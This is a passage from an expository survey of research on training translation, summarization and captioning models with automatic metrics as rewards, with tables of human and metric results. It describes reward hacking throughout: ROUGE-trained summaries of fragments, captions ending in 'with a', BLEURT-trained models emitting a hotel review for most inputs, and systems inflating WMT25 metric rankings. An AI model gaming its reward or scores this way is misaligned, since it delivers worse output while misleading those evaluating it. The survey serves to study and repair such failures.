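Training on BLEU beat training on cross-entropy for both Qwen models but not for Llama. The random reward is a useful control because a constant reward had once raised a translation model's BLEU as much as a real one. Here the random reward raised the larger Qwen model's score by one point and lowered the smaller one's by four, so the gains from training on BLEU did depend on what BLEU measured.

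Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of answers from two versions of the larger Qwen model, one trained on BLEU and the other on the reward model. They didn't know which was which and had not seen the outputs before. One rated the BLEU model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. The second researcher therefore preferred the reward model's answer in 47.5% of cases and, because the 52.5% includes ties, may have preferred the BLEU model's answer less often than that. The comparison supports the claim that the two models are roughly similar in quality. The evidence that the BLEU-trained model is better than the starting model or cross-entropy training comes from an automatic judge, not from people.

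After training, the larger Qwen model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the smaller one 52%. BLEU doesn't explain this side effect, since fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency already present in Qwen. They removed such openings before the human comparison to hide which model had written each answer, so the ratings don't reflect any annoyance the openings would cause.

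### Recent translation models

Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, used GRPO to train Qwen models that write out some reasoning before they translate. The reward for a correctly formatted answer was BLEU, COMETKiwi or the sum of the two. COMETKiwi is a learned metric that scores a translation against its source without using a reference. The researchers also evaluated the outputs with XCOMET, another learned metric, which they did not use in training. These are the results for the model with 7 billion parameters:

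| Reward | BLEU, to English | COMETKiwi, to English | XCOMET, to English | BLEU, to Chinese | COMETKiwi, to Chinese | XCOMET, to Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 18.2 | 68.3 | 85.0 | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| BLEU | 23.6 | 65.4 | 82.1 | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| COMETKiwi | 16.6 | 71.7 | 86.1 | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| Both | 24.0 | 70.8 | 86.2 | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

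For Chinese to English, training on BLEU raised BLEU by more than five points and lowered both learned metrics by about three. For English to Chinese, BLEU rose by nine points and the learned metrics rose by about one or less. Feng and colleagues describe the BLEU-trained translations as more literal. They report no human ratings, so the lower learned-metric scores for Chinese to English are a warning sign but don't show that readers would find those translations worse.

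Training on the sum of the two rewards produced a higher BLEU score than training on BLEU alone in both directions, and it did so for a smaller model too. As with SIMILE, adding information that BLEU lacks seems to have made BLEU easier to raise.

*Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to software manuals, where the translation must preserve the tree of tags that mark headings, links and buttons. The main reward, TreeSim, is 1 − e/n, where e is the number of edits needed to turn the output's tree into the reference's and n is the size of the larger tree. If the reference has 20 tags and the output's tree is missing one but otherwise matches, the output scores 0.95.

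Compared with cross-entropy training alone, TreeSim raised the share of documents with exactly the right structure by an average of 3.7 percentage points, and BLEU on the text by 0.2. The researchers also tried overlap metrics as rewards, and training on BLEU raised BLEU the most. Rewards for matching the reference's structure raised it too. Rewarding any valid arrangement of tags, whether or not it matched the reference, made both the structure and the text worse.

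One annotator compared the trained model's English-to-Japanese translations of 60 pages with those of a model given only instructions and examples. The trained model won 29 comparisons, lost 13 and tied 18. However, cross-entropy training before GRPO accounted for 80% of its advantage in exact structure and 93% of its advantage in BLEU. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the effect of the reward, because Song and colleagues had no ratings of the model as it was between the two stages. They acknowledge that a rigorous human evaluation is still needed.

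### Where BLEU was a useful reward

The human evaluations are small and measure different things:

| Study | Comparison | BLEU gain | Outputs judged | Human result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shen and colleagues | BLEU against cross-entropy | 5.2 to 7.2 | 100 sentences | Clearly better |
| *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* | GLEU against cross-entropy | 0.8 | 500 sentences | No clear change |
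| Wieting and colleagues | BLEU against cross-entropy | 0.1 to 0.6 | 200 sentences per language | No clear change |
| Wang and Sennrich | BLEU against cross-entropy, unfamiliar texts | 0.5 to 0.8 | 500 sentences per system | Fewer hallucinations |
| Chang and colleagues | BLEU against a reward model | – | 120 answers | Roughly equal |
| Feng and colleagues | BLEU against the starting model | 5.3 to 17.8 | None | – |
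| Song and colleagues | TreeSim against prompting | 2.7 | 60 pages | Better, mostly for other reasons |

People noticed a general improvement over cross-entropy only where BLEU had risen by more than five points. This fits the WMT25 estimate that two systems need to be about three points apart before human ratings are likely to confirm the difference. The gains at Google and in *Beyond BLEU* were too small to give a strong test of whether training on BLEU helps.

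BLEU can distinguish a complete translation from one missing half the content, but between two good translations its score depends largely on the choice of synonyms. In the previous section's model, suppose BLEU's random error has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the quality of the sampled outputs has a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation between score and quality is 0.83. If it has a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation is 0.45. BLEU is a better reward for a model that sometimes fails badly than for one that is consistently good. Answers to the 5,000 hardest requests probably varied a lot in quality, which may have made BLEU a better reward in the chat experiment.

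The low ratings in *Beyond BLEU* show that poor starting quality isn't enough, though. Its candidates were a model's eight most probable translations, which tend to resemble one another, and their BLEU scores differed by only 4.3 points on average. Shen and colleagues instead used random samples and the reference translation. The reference always has the best possible score, so their method also kept raising the probability of human translations. Some of their improvement may have come from this imitation rather than from BLEU's ranking of the other candidates.

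All these systems also started from models that already wrote fairly fluent text, and both Google's engineers and Wieting and colleagues kept cross-entropy in the loss. Training therefore used BLEU only to compare plausible outputs, which is much easier than recognizing good text in general.

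## Summaries and captions trained on overlap metrics

Training on BLEU did little measurable harm to translations, but models trained on ROUGE produced summaries that were much harder to read. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with the few bullet points printed next to each article on their websites as the reference summaries. The researchers trained a recurrent network on 287,113 articles with cross-entropy, then continued with self-critical training, using ROUGE-L as the reward. One version used ROUGE-L alone in this second stage, and another used a mixture of ROUGE-L and cross-entropy.

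For each of 100 test articles, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw the article, the reference summary and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which summary was which. Five workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 on readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article).

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
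| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| ROUGE-L and cross-entropy | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone raised ROUGE-L by 3.6 points and lowered readability by 2.6 points on the ten-point scale. If the difference between two models' ratings has a standard deviation of 2 across articles, the 95% margin is about ±0.4. The fall in readability is then far too large to be due to chance, but the mixed version's lead of about 0.3 over cross-entropy on both scales could be due to chance.

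### Why ROUGE rewards fragments

The published example uses an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, who couldn't start the Bahrain Grand Prix. According to the reference summary, Button missed a 100th start for McLaren, and Lewis Hamilton has qualified and finished ahead of Nico Rosberg all season. The summary from the model trained on ROUGE-L alone opens with two complete sentences about Button. It continues: "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain. Lewis Hamilton has." Even shorter fragments follow, including "In." and "And." as separate sentences. Yet this summary scores 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the cross-entropy model's summary and 44.0 for the mixed version's.

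A count by hand shows where the score comes from. The reference has 61 words if both halves of a hyphenated word count separately.

| Part of the summary | Words | Words that match | ROUGE-1 up to this point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two complete sentences | 28 | 14 | 31.5 |
| Three fragments with names | 14 | 13 | 52.4 |
| Remaining fragments | 11 | 3 | 52.6 |

The total differs slightly from the published 50.0, probably because the software splits words differently. The fragments with names add 21 points. They also attribute Hamilton's results to Button, who never started the race, but ROUGE-1 doesn't penalize this error because it only counts matching words.

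The last eleven words are nonsense, and they cost nothing. Let $m$ be the number of matching words, $c$ the length of the summary and $r$ the length of the reference. If precision and recall have equal weight, the score is $F = 2m/(c+r)$. One more word, with a probability $p$ of matching, raises the expected score if

$$\frac{2(m+p)}{c+1+r} > \frac{2m}{c+r}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{m}{c+r} = \frac{F}{2}.$$

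At a score of 0.52, a word needs only a 26% chance of matching, and three of the eleven words, or 27%, did match. At 0.39, this model's average ROUGE-L score, a 20% chance is enough. Words like "in" and "and" are so common that their chance of matching is often higher than 20%.

ROUGE-L is meant to require the right word order, but the usual version for summaries of several sentences checks order only within sentences. It compares each reference sentence with every summary sentence separately and pools the matches (see the formula in Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*). A one-word sentence "And." can therefore match an unused "and" anywhere in the reference. If Paulus and colleagues used this version as the reward, splitting the text into tiny sentences let its words match in any order.

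ROUGE-2 is harder to raise this way because it counts matching pairs of adjacent words, and the model trained on ROUGE-L alone scored slightly lower on it than the mixed version. But ROUGE-2 was no better as a reward. When Paulus and colleagues trained on it, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often ended abruptly.

Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, found that 46.4% of the captions from a self-critical model stopped mid-phrase, with endings such as "with a" or "on a", compared with none after cross-entropy training. The caption "a tall building with a clock tower with a" had a CIDEr score of 160, well above the model's average of 101.8. Removing the incomplete endings lowered that average to 96.1. Cross-entropy training had reached 89.8, so the incomplete endings accounted for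 nearly half of the 12-point gain.

Rennie and colleagues had already run into these fragments, and they report completely solving the problem by counting the end-of-caption marker as a word when they computed CIDEr. References almost never have "with a" just before that marker, so a caption that stops there gains n-grams that don't match and loses the credit for a proper ending. *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (2017) used the same fix for captions like "a woman is talking to a" and reports that it largely prevented them.

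Guo and colleagues kept the metric but restricted the model. During training, it could only choose words that completed a sequence of three or four words found at least five times in the human captions. This cut the average number of choices from over 9,000 to 56 and eliminated the loose endings. In 1,000 comparisons on 200 images, volunteers preferred the restricted model's caption 400 times and the unrestricted model's 251 times, and rated 349 pairs as equal. When Guo and colleagues replaced the list of sequences with a small neural language model, CIDEr reached 105.9, compared with 105.7 for the same network when it produced fragments. A high score therefore didn't require fragments, and training probably produced them just because they were easy to find.

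### Adding cross-entropy to the reward

Paulus and colleagues expected that a model might raise ROUGE without becoming more readable, which is why they tried the mixed loss

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{ROUGE}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{CE}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984.$$

The cross-entropy term can matter despite its weight of only 0.0016, because the two terms have different scales. Self-critical training weights a sampled summary by how much its ROUGE-L score exceeds that of the greedy summary. If ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1, a sample that leads by 0.05 counts about 31 times as much as the reference, and one that leads by 0.0016 counts about as much as the reference. The references also push the model consistently toward human wording, while the samples push it in many different directions.

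The added cross-entropy term penalizes the model for giving low probability to the words a person would write next. After "Lewis Hamilton has", a human writer continues with a verb. If the model stops there instead, ROUGE-L may hardly change. But if the probability of the reference's next word falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the cross-entropy for that word rises by $\ln 500$, or 6.2 nats.

This protection is incomplete, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gives to the human summaries, not on what else it writes. Suppose a model writes like a person half the time and in fragments the other half. Every human summary keeps at least half its probability, so cross-entropy rises by at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, for a whole summary. The divergence penalty that Stiennon and colleagues used with their reward model is averaged over the model's own outputs, so it includes the fragments.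 If the starting model gave all such fragmentary summaries together a probability of $e^{-20}$, the same half-and-half model would have a divergence of about 9 nats. A divergence penalty should therefore, in theory, be more likely to eliminate fragments, but Paulus and colleagues didn't test one.

On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the mixed loss kept only 39% of the ROUGE-L gain that the reward alone had produced over cross-entropy. On the New York Times articles, it kept 94%, with ROUGE-L at 40.41 for cross-entropy, 43.27 for the reward alone and 43.10 for the mixture. If the lost gain came mainly from fragments, training on ROUGE alone may have done less damage to the New York Times summaries, whose references are shorter. Only human ratings could show whether this is true, and the human evaluation covered only CNN and the Daily Mail.

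Better grammar also doesn't make a summary accurate. The mixed version's summary of the Bahrain article is in complete sentences, but one of them, "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", is wrong and barely makes sense.

### SPICE combined with CIDEr

Liu and colleagues fixed a flawed reward, SPICE, by adding a second metric with different flaws. Their model trained on SPICE alone described a photograph of a fire truck with phrases like "on a city street on a street with a bus on the street", and continued to the length limit. SPICE counts each object, attribute or relation only once, so repeating a phrase doesn't lower the score, and every extra phrase is another chance to match something in the references.

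CIDEr does penalize this kind of text, because most of its word sequences are missing from the references. Liu and colleagues therefore used the sum of SPICE and CIDEr, which they called SPIDEr. For comparison, they trained the same network on a weighted sum of the contest's standard metrics, which were BLEU, ROUGE, CIDEr and METEOR. METEOR is an overlap metric that also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches.

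The standard combination won on the leaderboard. Its CIDEr score was 1.013 (the scores quoted above are on a scale 100 times larger), compared with 0.984 for the best of the five leading entries and 0.947 for the same network trained with cross-entropy. Training on SPIDEr gave lower scores than the standard combination on all seven contest measures, including a CIDEr score of 1.000.

Human raters disagreed with the leaderboard. Three raters judged each caption for 492 test images as bad, okay, good or excellent, with the rating decided by majority vote. The researchers mainly wanted to avoid embarrassing errors, so they counted the captions rated at least okay, which made up 38% of those from the cross-entropy model. Both metric-trained versions did significantly better, and SPIDEr beat the standard combination by 4 percentage points (p = 0.014). For the fire truck image, the standard combination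 produced "a red bus driving down a city street", while the SPIDEr version named a fire truck.

In a separate check, raters accepted 87% of human captions, so every program was still far behind people. The result is therefore consistent with the BLEU experiments, in which rewards helped most when the starting model often failed badly.

Part of the advantage over cross-entropy may come from decoding. Liu and colleagues generated all captions with greedy decoding. Rennie and colleagues found that switching from greedy decoding to beam search raised a cross-entropy model's CIDEr from 90.9 to 94.0 but did not improve a model trained on CIDEr. A user study with beam search might therefore have found a smaller difference.

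Liu and colleagues also trained a version on CIDEr alone, which reached a CIDEr score of 0.995, but they left it out of the user study, so it is unclear whether SPICE was responsible for the better ratings. CIDEr is a strong reward by itself. Rennie and colleagues found that training on it also raised BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, whereas training on METEOR raised METEOR from 24.1 to 25.9 but lowered CIDEr from 90.9 to 80.5. They also trained on several metrics at once, which did not beat CIDEr alone overall, but they judged this by the same overlap metrics, on which SPIDEr also lost.

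### Other rewards for summaries

ROUGE gives "Hamilton" and "the" equal weight, and it can give a high score to a summary that contradicts its reference. Pasunuru and Bansal addressed these problems with two rewards. The first is a version of ROUGE-L that weights each word by a small network's estimate of how likely it is to be important. They trained the network on reading-comprehension questions, using the answers as examples of important words.

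The other reward uses a classifier to estimate the probability that each sentence of the summary follows logically from the reference, then averages these probabilities. *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards* had used a similar classifier in 2017 to lower the reward for captions with misleadingly high CIDEr scores. The paper gives examples of wrong captions that the classifier caught.

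Very short sentences can score too well on this test, so Pasunuru and Bansal multiplied the average by the ratio of the summary's length to the reference's. This creates an incentive to write too much. A summary with an average probability of 0.5 and 1.3 times the reference's length gets 0.65, while a summary of the right length with an average probability of 0.6 gets 0.6. The importance-weighted ROUGE-L reward presumably limits this padding, because unnecessary words lower its precision. They alternated between the two rewards from batch to batch, so they didn't have to choose weights for a sum.

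People compared summaries of 100 articles by Pasunuru and Bansal's new model with those by a 2017 system from See, Liu and Manning. They preferred the new model's summaries by 55 to 34 for relevance and 54 to 33 for readability, with the rest tied. If people had no real preference, splits this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The older system, however, was trained on cross-entropy. Pasunuru and Bansal also trained a model with plain ROUGE-L as the reward, which scored 36.66 on ROUGE-L against 37.10 for the model trained with the new rewards, but they did not ask people to compare those two. All their reward-trained models also kept cross-entropy in the loss. The votes are therefore evidence for the system as a whole, but they can't show that the new rewards were better than ROUGE.

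Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*. Their reward includes a test of whether a question-answering model can answer questions about the article by reading only the summary. A program makes each question by hiding a name in a sentence from the article, and the model tries to find the name. One score measures how well the model's answer matches the hidden name, and another is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Neither score requires a reference summary.

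They first checked these scores against the ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. The probability score had a rank correlation of 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance, compared with 0.13 and 0.18 for ROUGE-L. The ROUGE-L figures probably understate how well it matches human ratings of ordinary summaries, because a third of the summaries came from the model that had learned to exploit it.

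Scialom and colleagues then trained a different recurrent network on the same kind of news articles. They combined ROUGE-L with the two question-answering scores, either with equal weights or with weights fitted to half of the ratings. Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 new articles:

| Reward | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (cross-entropy only) | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
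| ROUGE-L | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Combination, equal weights | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Combination, fitted weights | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Fitted weights, also trained on the test articles | 37.96 | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| Human reference | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

The combination with fitted weights significantly improved relevance and barely changed readability. The model with the best relevance had also trained on the test articles, but without their reference summaries. Developers can do this because they always have the articles to be summarized, but each new batch requires extra training.

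ROUGE-L made up a third of the total weight under equal weighting and 23% under fitted weighting. The two models had almost the same total reward under the fitted formula, but their readability differed by a full point. The combined score alone would not have shown this difference.

The row for ROUGE-L also weakens the case for adding cross-entropy. Scialom and colleagues say that all their reward-trained models used a mixed loss, but readability still fell to 2.14, and summaries often began sensibly and then drifted into meaningless text. The weight on cross-entropy may explain this. Scialom and colleagues give it half the weight for the combined rewards but don't state its weight for this run. The right weight also depends on the scale of the ROUGE scores. If a program reports ROUGE from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the same $\gamma$ makes cross-entropy 100 times weaker relative to the reward.

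Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, avoided the problem by using ROUGE to train only the selection of sentences, not their wording. One network selects sentences from the article, and another, trained on cross-entropy and then kept fixed, rewrites them. If the selection network exploits ROUGE, it can choose odd sentences but cannot write fragments. In 300 comparisons with the system by See, Liu and Manning, people preferred the new summaries by 137 to 120 for relevance and 133 to 128 for readability. ROUGE-L rose from 36.38 to 38.54 without a detectable loss of readability, but neither difference in preference is statistically significant.

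### How far the two repairs go

Combining metrics removes a trick only if one of the metrics penalizes it enough. Suppose a trick raises metric $M_1$ by $a$ and lowers $M_2$ by $b$. It still increases the reward $w_1M_1 + w_2M_2$ whenever $w_1a > w_2b$. Repeated phrases lower the SPIDEr reward because they reduce CIDEr so much. Ending a caption in "with a" may still increase the reward, since it raises CIDEr and SPICE barely penalizes it.

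The number of metrics matters less than how different they are. The standard combination for captions included BLEU at four lengths, ROUGE, CIDEr and METEOR, but all of them count words shared with the references, so they share many weaknesses. Even with equal weights, CIDEr probably has more influence than SPICE, because SPICE can't exceed 1, while good captions can score above 1.6 on the contest's CIDEr scale. Alternating between metrics from batch to batch doesn't fully avoid this imbalance, because a reward with larger differences between summaries still produces larger updates.

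Researchers training large language models face the same choices. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) reward a summary for covering the topics of several source articles. In early trials, the summaries grew to as much as five times the intended length, so the researchers added a reward for the right length. To account for the rewards' different scales, they divide each reward's weight by its standard deviation. They report the strongest results when they also include ROUGE. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines problems that combining rewards can create.

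Other developers have moved away from references. *CCCaption* (2026) rewards a caption for the share of the image's facts that it covers and the share of its own claims that the image supports. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) trains a model to produce the outputs that minimum Bayes risk decoding would select from the model's own samples. This raised a Llama model's ROUGE-L on news summaries from 36.1 to 41.9 without using references in the reward. The gain of 5.8 points is larger than the one that made summaries less readable in 2017, but ROUGE can't show whether these summaries also became less readable. The clearest human evidence on ROUGE as a reward still comes from the recurrent networks of Paulus et al. and Scialom et al. Current language models already write far more fluently before this training, which may make fragments rarer or just harder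 to notice.

The human studies also only partly separate the effects of the two repairs, combining metrics in the reward and keeping cross-entropy in the loss. Liu and colleagues dropped cross-entropy once they switched to the reward, so their captions test a combination of metrics by itself. For summaries, every combination that people rated also had cross-entropy in the loss. Paulus and colleagues had raters compare one mixture of cross-entropy and ROUGE-L with each of the two alone. None of these studies had raters compare different mixtures for the same reward, although developers have to choose one. ROUGE-L can't guide that choice, because it was highest without any cross-entropy.

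## Learned metrics as training targets

BLEU and ROUGE only count the words that a text shares with a reference. Developers can instead train a metric to predict human ratings. BLEURT and COMET, both published in 2020, are well-known examples in translation.

BLEURT is built on BERT, a language model that represents text as vectors. It reads a candidate and a reference together and outputs one score. According to *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021), BLEURT first learned to predict automatically computed quantities, including BLEU and BERTScore, for synthetic sentence pairs, and then learned from human ratings collected for WMT between 2017 and 2019. COMET is built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, and also reads the source sentence.

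In the rating stage, both metrics minimize a squared error,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \big(m(x_i, y_i, r_i) - h_i\big)^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the human rating of translation $y_i$, $r_i$ is the reference and $m$ is the metric's score. BLEURT ignores the source $x_i$. This is another surrogate loss, so the chain is now longer. One training run fits the metric to a sample of ratings, and a second fits the translation model to the metric.

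The squared error is an average over the texts that people rated. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, and there is a kind of text that people rate 0 and the metric rates 1. If one rated text in 10,000 is of this kind, these texts add only 0.0001 to the squared error, so the metric's developers would probably not notice them. A translation model that learned to write only such texts would get a perfect score for worthless output. A learned metric's errors, unlike BLEU's, are hidden in millions of parameters, and often the practical way to find them is to optimize against the metric.

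### Training on BLEURT, with human judges

Shu, Yoo and Ha trained Transformers to translate German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English, first with cross-entropy and then with BLEURT as the reward. For each source sentence, beam search produced ten candidates. Let $y^+$ be the candidate with the highest reward $R$, $y^-$ the one with the lowest, and $s$ the translation model's own score. The loss is

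$$\max\Big(0,\ \alpha\big(R(y^+) - R(y^-)\big) - s(y^+) + s(y^-)\Big).$$

The loss falls to zero once the model scores $y^+$ above $y^-$ by a margin proportional to their difference in reward. An older loss compared $y^+$ with the candidate the model currently scored highest, but training with it was unstable. That candidate was sometimes nearly as good as $y^+$, and lowering its score could move a worse candidate to the top.

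For comparison, they also trained models on smoothed BLEU:

| Source language | BLEU: cross-entropy | BLEU: trained on smoothed BLEU | BLEU: trained on BLEURT | BLEURT: cross-entropy | BLEURT: trained on smoothed BLEU | BLEURT: trained on BLEURT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 30.21 | 30.98 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.47 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
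| Russian | 34.20 | 35.11 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 28.92 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.202 |

Training on BLEURT lowered BLEU in three of the four languages, by eight points for Japanese. Shu and colleagues report the BLEURT gains as relative increases of 11% to 80%, but these percentages mean little because the scale in this version of BLEURT has an arbitrary zero point. BLEURT scores had a standard deviation of 0.48 across a mixed sample of translations, so the largest gain, 0.069 for Russian, is about a seventh of a standard deviation.

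Workers on Mechanical Turk then compared the models' translations from German, Russian and Japanese. There were 50 sentences per language for each pair of models, with three workers per sentence and a majority vote. The workers mostly judged against the reference, since few could read the source. These are the combined results, with ties making up the rest:

| Comparison | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
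| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEURT against cross-entropy | 24% to 22% | 21% to 21% | 23% to 17% |
| Smoothed BLEU against cross-entropy | 26% to 16% | 21% to 17% | 22% to 16% |
| BLEURT against smoothed BLEU | 27% to 23% | 23% to 23% | 25% to 22% |

Shu and colleagues conclude that training on BLEURT tends to improve adequacy and coverage (no content is missing). The votes lean slightly that way, but a lead like BLEURT's 23% to 17% would occur about three times in ten if people had no real preference. The widest margin in the table is for smoothed BLEU, which beat cross-entropy on adequacy by 26% to 16%.

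The Japanese result is more informative. The BLEURT-trained model had lost eight BLEU points, which would normally suggest much worse translations, but it trailed the cross-entropy model on adequacy by only 29% to 26% and beat it on coverage by 22% to 20%. Shu and colleagues also examined 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and smoothed BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. In one of the better ones, "the latest scientific breakthroughs" had replaced "modern scientific breakthroughs" where the reference had "recent scientific achievements".

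They also noticed a weakness in BLEURT. In a constructed sentence about a basketball coach, replacing one player's incorrect surname with another incorrect one changed the score considerably. They suspect that rare words make the metric erratic.

### Universal translations

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a much worse failure in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. They took Transformers trained on cross-entropy and trained them further with minimum risk training, using one metric at a time as the reward and 12 candidates from beam search. The table shows the percentage change in each metric for English to German when the metric used in training peaked. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

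| Metric used in training | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERTScore | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +4.6 | +4.3 |
| BLEURT | -100 | -107 | +15 | -435 | -423 |
| COMET | -15 | -3 | +2 | +13 | +11 |
| UniTE | -32 | -12 | -0.4 | +3 | +19 |

BLEURT and UniTE are both metrics trained on human ratings. The model trained to maximize BLEURT learned to translate most sentences as praise for a hotel. Its most common output, in German, described the location as excellent and the staff as "hilfehilfsbereit", a non-word that means something like "help-helpful". The model produced this text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a version differing by one capital letter for another 386.

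BLEURT scored the hotel text 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation because it scores well against any reference. They also found universal translations for BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text. For German to English, one was the word "Mallorca!" repeated many times.

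The hotel text probably came from the translation data, which contains many hotel reviews with nearly identical wording. A model trained on these reviews gives such sentences some probability even when the source is about something else, so they can appear among the candidates. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT gives them high scores because BLEURT's own training data had a similar bias.

They report that the collapse with BLEURT occurred for English to German and English to Chinese. For translation into English, training on BLEURT also raised COMET and UniTE. This may explain why Shu and colleagues, whose models all translated into English, saw no such collapse. They also used a different version of BLEURT and a different loss, which could also explain the difference.

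Yan and colleagues tried two remedies for English to German. The first mixed cross-entropy into the loss and worked best when minimum risk training had a weight of 0.4 or 0.6. At those weights, BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable while the metrics trained on ratings rose. The second combined BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET, and the repeated sentences disappeared in both cases.

If all 3,003 translations of a test set are different, the entropy of the outputs is $\log_2 3003$, or 11.55 bits. With BLEURT alone, the entropy was 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. With either combination, it returned to 11.55 bits. The model therefore no longer repeated translations, but entropy doesn't measure their quality. Yan and colleagues assessed quality with other automatic metrics and reported no human ratings. They point out that their method can't find a defect that all the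 metrics share.

### Metric bias and the WMT25 rankings

Most exploitation of learned metrics is less visible than "Mallorca!". A system can translate well and still get part of its score from the metric's errors. This also happens without training if a program uses the metric for best-of-n selection. The same metric, and others with similar errors, then overrate the system, which researchers call metric bias.

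The earlier model with normal errors gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. Suppose a program picks the best of 128 translations by a metric whose errors vary as much as quality does. Quality rises by 1.8 standard deviations, and the score rises by 3.7. If a second metric has errors of the same size, and they have a correlation of $c$ with the first metric's errors, its score rises by $1.8 + 1.8c$. With $c = 0$, the second metric measures the improvement correctly. With $c = 0.5$, its score rises by 2.7, so switching metrics removes only half of the exaggeration.

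At WMT25, eleven of the 36 teams reported using minimum Bayes risk decoding, and nine reported using quality estimation, or scoring a translation without a reference. The organizers warned about such systems in their *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. For most languages, that ranking combined XCOMET, COMETKiwi, MetricX and two versions of GEMBA, one with GPT-4.1 as the judge and one with Command A. The organizers hoped that GEMBA would reduce the bias, but some teams had already used it as a reward.

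Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report the human results in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, had ranked first on automatic metrics in every language pair but one. Human raters judged Gemini 2.5 Pro the best system overall, and it reached the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the rankings differed because the developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT had trained it with GRPO on XCOMET and on GEMBA, which used DeepSeek V3 as its language model.

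The next table compares average places in the two rankings. It counts only machine systems that people rated, and excludes Egyptian Arabic (discussed below) and two languages for which the organizers didn't trust learned metrics. Laniqo appears in 11 of the remaining 13 language pairs and Algharb in 10.

| System | Average automatic place | Average human place | Reported use of metrics or reranking |
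| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 3.5 | XCOMET and GEMBA as training rewards |
| CommandA-WMT | 6.0 | 8.3 | Minimum Bayes risk decoding |
| Laniqo | 13.9 | 17.4 | Minimum Bayes risk decoding, quality estimation |
| Algharb | 8.4 | 6.2 | Minimum Bayes risk decoding, quality estimation |
| Claude 4 | 10.3 | 6.2 | None; the organizers prompted it directly |

A system in first place can only fall, so some of Shy-hunyuan-MT's drop would be expected from chance alone. It remained a very good system, the best in its size class for 10 language pairs. Laniqo's fall is harder to explain by chance, since human raters ranked it last in 8 of its 11 language pairs. Claude 4, a general chat model, rose four places on average.

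Algharb doesn't fit the pattern. It used the same two kinds of reranking as Laniqo, yet it ranked higher in the human evaluation than on the metrics. Reranking can improve translations as well as inflate their scores, and for a team with a strong model, the improvement may be larger than the inflation. The two rankings can't separate these effects, because nobody rated the same systems with and without reranking.

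The largest fall outside Egyptian Arabic was in English to Japanese, where In2x went from 2nd place to 12th of 18. Its developers had used minimum Bayes risk decoding and combined several models. Mistral Medium, which the organizers had only prompted, rose from 10th to 3rd.

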